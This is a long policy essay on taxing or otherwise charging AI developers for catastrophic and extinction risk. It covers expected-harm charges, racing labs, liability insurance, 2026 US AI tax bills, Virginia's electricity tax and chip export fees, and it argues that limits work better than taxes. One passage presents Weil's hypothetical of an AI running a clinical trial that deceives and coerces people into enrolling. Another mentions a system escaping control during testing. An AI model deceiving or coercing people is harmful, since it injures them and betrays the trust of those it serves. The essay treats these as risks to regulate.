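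Disagreement about the risk lowers the charge but can still leave it large. As with carbon, the charge should be based on the average of the possible harms, weighted by probability. A legislature that was 90% sure a programme was harmless, but gave a 10% chance to an added risk of 1 in 1,000, should therefore treat the risk as 1 in 10,000. The charge would still be $340 billion. A sceptic could fairly object that this reasoning lets anyone with a frightening enough story justify a tax. The reasoning is persuasive only if the 10% comes from evidence or from people with a good record of judging such things.

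*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee in advance for acting as their insurer of last resort. The government would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, using a method designed to get honest answers. In this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. They are rewarded if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. The fees would go back to the industry to fund safety research.

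This method would be more careful than the one American regulators used to set nuclear indemnity fees, which multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. But experts can all be wrong even when they answer honestly. A developer facing a charge of hundreds of billions of dollars would also gain far more from a low estimate than a survey could pay it for an accurate one, so the developers' answers deserve little weight.

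### Beliefs that regulators can't see

Developers may also expect less harm than the government does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who can test a product on a limited number of people and then either release it widely or withdraw it.

If the government charges for damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases products that society would be better off without. Charging in advance mostly solves this, because the developer has to pay the government's estimate of the harm, whatever the developer believes. The only remaining error is that the developer underestimates the harm to itself, which is a tiny part of the total harm.

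Testing is harder to tax correctly. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it tests on too many people. The government could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more, but then they would pretend to be pessimistic.

When beliefs are hidden, the best tax on wide release in this model is either zero or the product's entire price, which amounts to a ban. This result depends partly on the simplifying assumption that every user values the product equally and adds the same harm, so either everyone should have it or nobody should. If users varied more, a tax in between could be best. But the assumption is fairly realistic for extinction risk, since a company either trains a dangerous system or doesn't.

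Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the government should limit the size of tests and then approve or forbid release. In their model this gives the best possible result, even if developers couldn't pay for the damage they might do. But they assume that withdrawing a product after a bad test ends the harm. A system that escaped human control during a test would break that assumption, so regulators would also have to decide which systems were too dangerous to build or test at all.

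### The first lab and the fifth

Unlike the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, the risk from an AI system depends on whether another company has already built something similar.

Suppose five labs are racing to build the same dangerous system, which would be worth $30 billion to each lab's users. The first lab to build it adds $272 billion of expected harm, because it introduces a new danger. Each later lab adds only $17 billion. Together, the five labs add $340 billion of expected harm, equivalent to an added extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, and produce $150 billion of benefits.

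If the government assumes that the other labs will go ahead anyway, it charges each lab $17 billion. All five then build the system, and society loses a net $190 billion, even though each charge correctly measures the expected harm that lab adds. If the government instead charges $272 billion to whichever lab goes first, none of them will build it. The second lab can't rely on the first to pay that charge, because if the first drops out, the second would owe it instead.

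That solution fails if one of the five labs is in a country without the tax. Once the foreign lab has built the system, $17 billion is the right charge for the other four, and they all build it too. The correct tax therefore depends on how many labs the government can tax. Without an agreement between countries, it could be a small fraction of the correct worldwide tax on the same system.

A tax on computing power would not reflect these differences, because it would charge the fifth lab as much as the first for the same amount of computation. A government could reduce the problem by taxing only models more capable than the best existing one, at a rate that rises with the gap in capability.

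Two equally powerful AI systems may carry different risks, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former advocate of carbon taxes, points out in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). A tax on size alone gives a lab no reward for taking more care. Weil would rather tax "misalignment", an AI system's tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend, but he thinks nobody can yet measure that risk before release.

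### Benefits to other people

AI may also help people who neither build nor buy it, which would be a reason to tax it less. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that the right rate might be negative. Chipmakers learn to make cheaper chips as they produce more of them, and later buyers benefit. Computing power, like electricity, also leads to inventions whose value its producers don't capture. Albrecht doesn't think economists know enough to design a good subsidy, and distrusts arguments from external effects in general, since anyone can assert that AI is "wonderful or going to kill us".

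The right charge is the expected harm minus these uncaptured benefits. If the benefits to outsiders were as large as OpenAI's annual revenue, they would cancel out an added extinction risk of 1 in 68,000. To cancel out a risk of 1 in 1,000, they would have to total $3.4 trillion, or about 12% of a year's US GDP. AI could plausibly produce that much over several decades. But if a tax delayed a programme by two years, until its developers could make it safer, outsiders would lose only two years of the benefits.

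Albrecht also cites a result from tax theory that governments shouldn't tax goods businesses use to make other goods, such as steel or computing power. That is good advice for raising revenue, but it doesn't rule out charging for harm. Coal is also mostly an input to other products, and the case for taxing its emissions doesn't depend on who burns it.

His practical objections are harder to answer. A legal definition of taxable compute might be so narrow that companies could avoid the tax by relabelling their work, or so broad that it covered video games. Companies could also train their models abroad. A reply on the blog Bayesian Investor points out that data centres take years to move, which would make a temporary tax easier to enforce than a permanent one. Moving training abroad would leave the extinction risk unchanged, and the government would lose both the revenue and its control over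 the training.

Longer lives could be AI's largest benefit. Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), examines how large a one-time risk of AI killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. It finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

A rough calculation shows why. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a training programme brought medical advances forward by a year, and those advances prevented a tenth of that year's deaths, it would save 300,000 lives. That nearly offsets the 340,000 expected deaths from an added extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and would gain fewer years than the average American would lose in extinction.

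A Pigouvian tax would subtract only the part of this benefit that nobody pays the developer for. Patients pay for medicine, and whatever the developer earns from it already rewards it for building the system. But a developer would capture only a small part of the value of 300,000 lives, so a tax that ignored the rest could stop a programme worth running.

Other assumptions give the opposite result. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider an extinction risk that builds up as AI raises output. In versions of their model where total future welfare is unlimited even without advanced AI, a planner refuses to build advanced AI, however small the added risk.

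### Charging after a near miss

Weil's alternative, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make developers pay through the courts. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In the example he gives on AXRP, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A few hundred people fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them for their injuries and also pay for having released a system that might have done something much worse.

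Suppose the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans in the second case, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $3.4 billion from the second, or $4.4 billion in total. If the system has only a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages would have to be twice that total, or $8.8 billion, for the developer to expect to pay the full cost.

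Liability has an advantage over a tax because the court can learn from how the system failed, and the government doesn't have to work out in advance what would make it safe. But an optimistic developer might still expect never to be sued, which is the weakness Guerreiro and colleagues found in charging afterwards. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk.

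The plan would first require changes to American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. The plan also depends on near misses, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that smaller harms closely linked to the catastrophic ones may be hard to find. Weil accepts that some dangers may give no warning. In an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute, he adds that courts couldn't feasibly hold the first lab responsible for harm from the race it sets off.

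Punitive damages also have to be small enough for someone to pay. Weil puts the largest available insurance policies at around $10 billion. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, a policy that size would cover an added extinction risk of only about 1 in 340,000.

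## Whether the record on older taxes carries over to AI

By early December 2026, American politicians had proposed taxes on AI companies' revenue, shares and electricity, and Virginia had enacted a tax on data centres' electricity use. None of the rates seems to be based on an estimate of catastrophic risk. Any AI tax would probably be far too low to reflect a serious risk of extinction, as the record on older taxes suggests, but AI differs from carbon and petrol in ways that weaken parts of the argument from that record.

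### Taxes on tokens, shares, electricity and chips

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describe the main proposals in Congress. The table also includes Virginia's tax and the federal fees on chips sold to China.

| Measure | Charge | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's House bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Public jobs | In committee since August 2026 |
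| Sanders's Senate bill | Half the shares of each large AI company | Dividends and public services | In committee since June 2026 |
| Salinas's House bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres | Housing, public lands, infrastructure | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Wyden's draft Senate bill | A tax on data centre operators' receipts | Help for displaced workers | Draft published in October 2026 |
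| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used by data centres | State revenue | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Chip export fees | 15%, later 25%, of revenue from certain chips sold to China | A government share in return for permission to export | Announced in 2025 |

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and companies often bill customers by the token. Representative Greg Casar's bill would raise its tax rates if unemployment exceeded 5%. All the revenue would go into a job-creation fund, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in a national emergency, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that the tax would help offset the tax break companies get for automating a job. At a 3% rate, OpenAI would owe about $1.5 billion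 a year on annualized revenue of $50 billion. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), lists referrals to two committees.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is much larger. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) cites estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 in the first year. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June.

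Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use has an unusual cap of $600 million a year, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. The state refunds anything above that to the data centres. The Virginia General Assembly, which set the rate in *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), estimated that the tax would raise the same amount. Data centres reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Above that, the rate after refunds falls as the industry grows, and at 80 billion it would be 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

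The chip fees began as a deal in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. President Trump then allowed exports of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful, for a 25% fee that the government collects when the chips enter the United States for a security review (Tom's Hardware). The Constitution bars taxes on exports, and sending the chips through the country helps avoid that ban (Sri, *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*, 2026). Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US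 Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

### Tax breaks for the same companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia kept its exemption when it introduced the electricity tax, partly out of concern that ending it before its scheduled expiry in 2035 would damage the state's reputation with investors (Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*).

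The federal tax code also favours machines over workers. A company that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the whole cost in the first year, even if it pays with a ten-year loan. If it instead pays a worker $500,000 over ten years, it must spread the deduction over those years. With a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the earlier deduction is worth about $20,000, or 4% of the machine's price. The Tax Foundation defends immediate deductions as neutral treatment of investment, which is reasonable when a company pays cash but less so when it also deducts the interest on a loan.

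Senator Ron Wyden's draft would end this deduction for data centres, along with their research credits and some other tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Virginia's tax, at $600 million a year, is less than 1% of the $75 billion. Much of that $75 billion is unrelated to AI, but the effective tax rate on American AI, after subtracting tax breaks, is probably still negative.

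### What the rates are based on

None of Ramzanali's 34 options, which range from water fees for data centres to taxes on layoffs, is a charge for catastrophic risk. The proposals Faivre and Cen list likewise concern jobs, wealth and the effects of data centres. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, mention global security among lawmakers' worries, and complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before anyone had settled what a tax was for.

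Sanders's bill comes closest to addressing catastrophe. A commission would vote the public's shares, appoint directors and promote several goals, including public safety. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him saying that this would let Americans prevent harmful AI developments. But the tax itself would take half of a company's shares regardless of how careful the company is.

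The $1.5 billion that OpenAI would owe under the House bill happens to be the right yearly charge for an added extinction risk of about 1 in 2.3 million. Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour can be compared with a harm that economists have measured, the climate damage from generating electricity. An average American kilowatt-hour releases roughly 0.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which does about 9 cents of damage by EPA's estimate. The tax's enacted share is therefore 0.12 for climate damage alone.

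### The argument from older taxes

The case that politics would keep an AI tax ineffective has five steps:

1. Legislatures usually tax harmful activities at less than the estimated harm.
2. They do so because of lobbying, voter resistance and national interest.
3. The same pressures apply to AI.
4. An AI tax would therefore be far below the rate that the risk justifies.
5. A tax that low would do little to slow AI development.

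### Taxes above the estimate

Governments tend to set these taxes below the estimated harm, but not always. British petrol duty in 2000 was more than double the estimated harm from petrol use. The British landfill tax is probably well above the estimated harm from landfill, and American cigarette taxes are probably well above the estimated harm from smoking if harm to smokers doesn't count.

Those taxes exceeded fairly small estimates of harm, though. Smokers can afford a cigarette tax several times the estimated harm of 45 cents a pack. Where the estimated harm is large compared with what payers are used to paying, governments have charged a much smaller share of it: about 8% for carbon, 7–15% for banking crises in Britain, and 16% for a $100 billion nuclear accident. The earlier example of a $3.4 trillion charge for a training programme that adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction clearly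 belongs with these large harms.

There are only a few such cases, and they aren't independent, since the same legislatures set many of the rates. They are good evidence that legislatures don't charge in full for very large harms, but poor evidence of what fraction of a new harm's cost they would tax.

### Rates that nobody based on harm

Lobbying, voter resistance and national interest only roughly explain the gaps for older taxes. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and each fails to explain some cases. National interest, for example, doesn't explain Sweden's high carbon tax.

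The list also leaves out a simpler cause. Legislatures often want a certain amount of revenue and rarely start from an estimate of harm. Virginia's cap equals the revenue forecast, which suggests that lawmakers worked back from the sum they wanted. Starting from a revenue target makes a low AI tax more likely, because opponents don't have to defeat a risk-based rate that nobody has proposed.

Some politicians may also choose a low rate because they think the danger is small. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues that governments shouldn't design taxes for outlandish AI scenarios. A legislator who agrees, but who would tax a proven danger in full, can leave extinction out of the rate without giving in to political pressure. People disagree much more about the size of the danger from AI than from carbon, so less of any gap between AI's estimated external costs and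 its tax rate would be evidence of political failure.

### Few payers and an unpopular industry

Voters resist taxes they expect to pay, and few would pay an AI tax directly. A 3% tax would add at most 60 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. AI companies, like cigarette smokers, are a minority that the majority can tax at little cost to itself.

The AI industry is also unpopular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Polls like this overstate support for a real measure. A survey overestimated the vote for Washington State's carbon tax by 23 points, and an error that large here would mean actual support of 41%. But opponents of the carbon tax could warn voters about their own fuel bills, and the AI industry has no equally good warning against a small tax.

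Tech companies used to protect their tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to move elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. That threat lost much of its force when other states began considering restrictions or moratoriums, and state senate Democrats bet that they had the leverage and public support for a tax. The idea has some Republican support too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

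AI companies have endorsed some kinds of taxation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that extreme inequality would justify a more robust tax policy, and warned billionaires that the alternative was "a bad version designed by a mob". OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said it was willing to pay a 10% tax on tokens. These measures would all share the gains from AI, but none would charge a company more for building a more dangerous system.

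Lobbying is also easier when a tax has few payers. The methane charge would have fallen on a few hundred facilities, and Congress postponed it before anyone paid. Sanders told reporters that AI companies were harder to negotiate with because they could spend money against their opponents in elections. A lab facing a large charge on a single training programme would fight especially hard, because it couldn't pass the cost on to its customers.

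Voters would also have more to lose from a prohibitive tax than from a 3% one. A prohibitive tax could take away products they use at work and would hurt anyone whose pension fund owns AI shares. The popularity of a small AI tax is therefore weak evidence that a large one would be popular.

### Rivalry with China

National interest is a weaker reason to undertax AI than to undertax carbon, because extinction would kill every American. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would want to charge the full $3.4 trillion if that prevented extinction.

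An American tax on AI might not prevent the danger, however. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down at home while it moved ahead elsewhere, and that he would rather the United States made the decisions than China. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes a similar argument about competitiveness. If a Chinese lab would build the same system anyway, an American tax removes much less of the danger, as in the earlier example of five labs racing to build it.

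The objection that a tax would help foreign rivals is strongest when a rival is close behind and no agreement with it is possible. A tax that delayed American labs by a few months might do little harm if the nearest foreign lab was further behind than that. But legislators can cite the race as a reason for a low rate even if they don't believe it is close. Governments have used the same fear of losing industry to justify free carbon permits.

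Other countries may find it even harder to tax American labs. When European countries taxed digital services, most of the companies that paid were American, and the US government threatened tariffs in response. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect similar pressure against taxes on AI tokens and suggest that groups of countries act together.

### After a disaster

A serious AI accident could make voters and legislators far more willing to act, much as the Surgeon General's first report on smoking led states to raise cigarette taxes.

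After the 2008 financial crisis, the nearest precedent for a sudden disaster, governments responded mainly with capital rules and imposed small levies or none. Similarly, an AI accident would probably lead to inspections and bans sooner than to a charge in the trillions.

A government also has to survive a disaster to respond to it. An accident that killed thousands might lead to much stricter policy, but nobody can rely on one happening before a larger disaster.

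### A constant share or a ceiling

A tax on AI risk could be far below the right rate and still be high enough to stop a programme. Governments charge 8% of the harm from the carbon emissions they cover. If a legislature charged the same share for AI, a programme that added a 1 in 1,000 risk would owe $272 billion. That is more than five years of OpenAI's revenue, so the tax would stop the programme despite a 92% shortfall. The carbon share falls to 2% when unpriced emissions are included, and at that rate the programme would still owe $68 billion.

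The result is very different if politics limits how high the tax can go. The table assumes that OpenAI runs one new training programme a year and pays the House bill's 3% tax, or $1.5 billion, regardless of the risk.

| Added chance of extinction | Full charge | 8% of the charge | Enacted share under the 3% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | $272 billion | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $27 billion | 0.004 |
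| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $2.7 billion | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $272 million | 0.44 |
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $27 million | 4.4 |

The last row is an exception to the argument. If the added risk is below about 1 in 2.3 million, the 3% tax is higher than the risk justifies. Someone who thinks the risk is that small should worry that an AI tax will be too high, at least if extinction is the only harm it has to cover.

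The evidence strongly favours a ceiling. Carbon prices did not rise with the EPA's estimate after 2023. The AI proposals tie their charges to revenue, share ownership, electricity or unemployment, so doubling the estimated chance of extinction would not change any of the charges. Virginia's legislature wrote a ceiling of $600 million into the law.

The ceiling is much less certain. Virginia's is the only AI tax a legislature has enacted, and sponsors may ask for less than they could get. But even a tax that is very high by ordinary standards would fall short of the $3.4 trillion charge. Taxes make up about two thirds of the price of a cheap bottle of vodka in New York City. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be $33 billion, or 1% of that charge.

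Only Sanders's proposal breaks this pattern. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, half the company is worth $750 billion, or 22% of the charge for a 1 in 1,000 risk. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but its size suggests that the ceiling could be much higher for a tax on a few companies' shareholders than for a tax on the public.

The prediction of an 8% share may also be unrealistic because a legislature prepared to charge a company five times its yearly revenue wants the programme to stop, and could ban it instead.

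### How much a small tax would slow AI

If companies passed on the whole 3% and customers bought 1% less for every 1% rise in price, customers would use about 3% less AI. Virginia's electricity tax probably has an even smaller effect. For a chip that costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, the tax would be about $96 a year, or 0.3% of the chip's price.

Critics disagree about how much tax changes matter. Patel and Gordon wrote for the Brookings Institution that a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption and do "far less than its supporters hope". The Tax Foundation warns that ending data centres' deductions could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, expects companies to build them even without subsidies because demand is strong. Lincicome's view fits the arithmetic better, at least for charges of a few per cent.

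A tax on revenue hurts companies that are losing money, because they owe it whether or not they make a profit. An extra $1.5 billion a year could matter to a company struggling to raise funds, but it would matter much less to one whose investors expect it to be worth a trillion dollars.

Sanders's bill could slow development considerably. A company would have to give the fund one new share for every share it later issued to investors or staff. Raising $10 billion from investors would therefore mean giving the fund another $10 billion of shares. Selling shares to pay for training would become much more expensive for labs, although they could borrow instead.

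The more serious problem with a small token tax is that it misses training and labs' internal use of their models. A model in training has no customers, so a tax on sales doesn't cover it. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales to businesses and tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. Korinek, an economist with an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, similarly recommends separating final AI services from productive capital. This is sound advice for raising revenue, but a tax on final consumers wouldn't reach a system that a lab uses only for its own research, and that system may be the lab's most dangerous.

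A tax as small as those now proposed would do almost nothing to reduce extinction risk through its effect on prices. Under the squared rule, a tax with an enacted share of 0.0004 removes less than 0.1% of the loss, which is close to the result if a training programme is treated as all-or-nothing.

### What a small tax could still do

A small tax could pay for oversight of AI. Faivre and Cen point out that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, and that many tools for auditing AI systems are still immature. The $1.5 billion from OpenAI alone would employ 3,000 experts at $500,000 each. The House bill would spend its revenue on jobs programmes instead, so it would fund oversight only if its sponsors decided to change that.

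Collecting the tax would also produce information. Irwin and colleagues propose three ways to check the number of tokens a company reports. Cloud providers, which run many companies' models, would first compare the reports with their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard rate based on typical use, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's workings. Companies that run models on their own computers could escape these checks, so governments might also need a register of advanced chips.

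Tokens are a poor unit for this purpose because, as Wamhoff and colleagues point out, each company defines its own, and the same prompt can produce different counts in different models. Computing power is a better measure of training, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as companies learn to do more with less computing power. Sanders's bill handles this by having the Treasury adjust its threshold for large models every year. A government that wanted to limit dangerous training would also need records of the computing power used.

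A small tax could also grow. The House bill's rates rise automatically with unemployment, and a legislature could link them to the results of safety tests instead. Older taxes give only modest reason to hope for such increases. The British landfill tax rose steeply, but Britain had to meet binding European targets, while France and Canada abandoned scheduled rises in their carbon taxes. A tax set as a percentage of revenue at least keeps up with inflation, unlike Virginia's charge per kilowatt-hour.

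The revenue could become a reason to protect the industry. If every American received $1,000 a year from a fund that owned half of the AI companies, voters would have a direct interest in those companies' growth. Under that pressure, the commission might fail in its duty to promote public safety.

The chip fees show how a payment can replace a restriction. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China for security reasons, then allowed some of them in return for a share of the revenue. A 25% fee does not make a chip less useful to a foreign military. Similarly, a small AI tax would do harm if legislators accepted it in place of safety rules. That danger seems greater than any damage the tax might do to innovation.

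### Limits instead of prices

A government that wants to stop a dangerous programme with a tax has to know what the programme is worth to the company. If it charges $40 billion for a programme worth $50 billion, the company pays and goes ahead, and the public bears the whole risk. A ban on training above a certain level of danger avoids that mistake. It also fits how governments already regulate nuclear reactors and banks, mainly through licences and capital rules.

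The leading AI companies' own plans rely on limits and tests and don't charge for the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The same month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies may prefer rules partly because rules can protect them from new competitors, so their support doesn't show which rules are best.

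Limits share several of a tax's weaknesses. Someone still has to measure the danger, and a foreign lab can ignore an American rule. A limit also gives a company no reason to make its system safer than the rule requires. The fear of losing to China applies at least as strongly to a ban as to a tax. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that AI bills of all kinds were making little progress in Congress.

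A tax is politically easier to pass than most other laws, which need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress can pass a tax by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A later majority can repeal it just as easily, as the history of the methane charge suggests.

Limits are a better main instrument than a tax for reducing extinction risk, because a mistaken tax rate could let a dangerous programme go ahead, and legislatures are very unlikely to set the rate high enough. A tax of a few per cent would be more useful for paying the inspectors, and it could be enacted before the limits.
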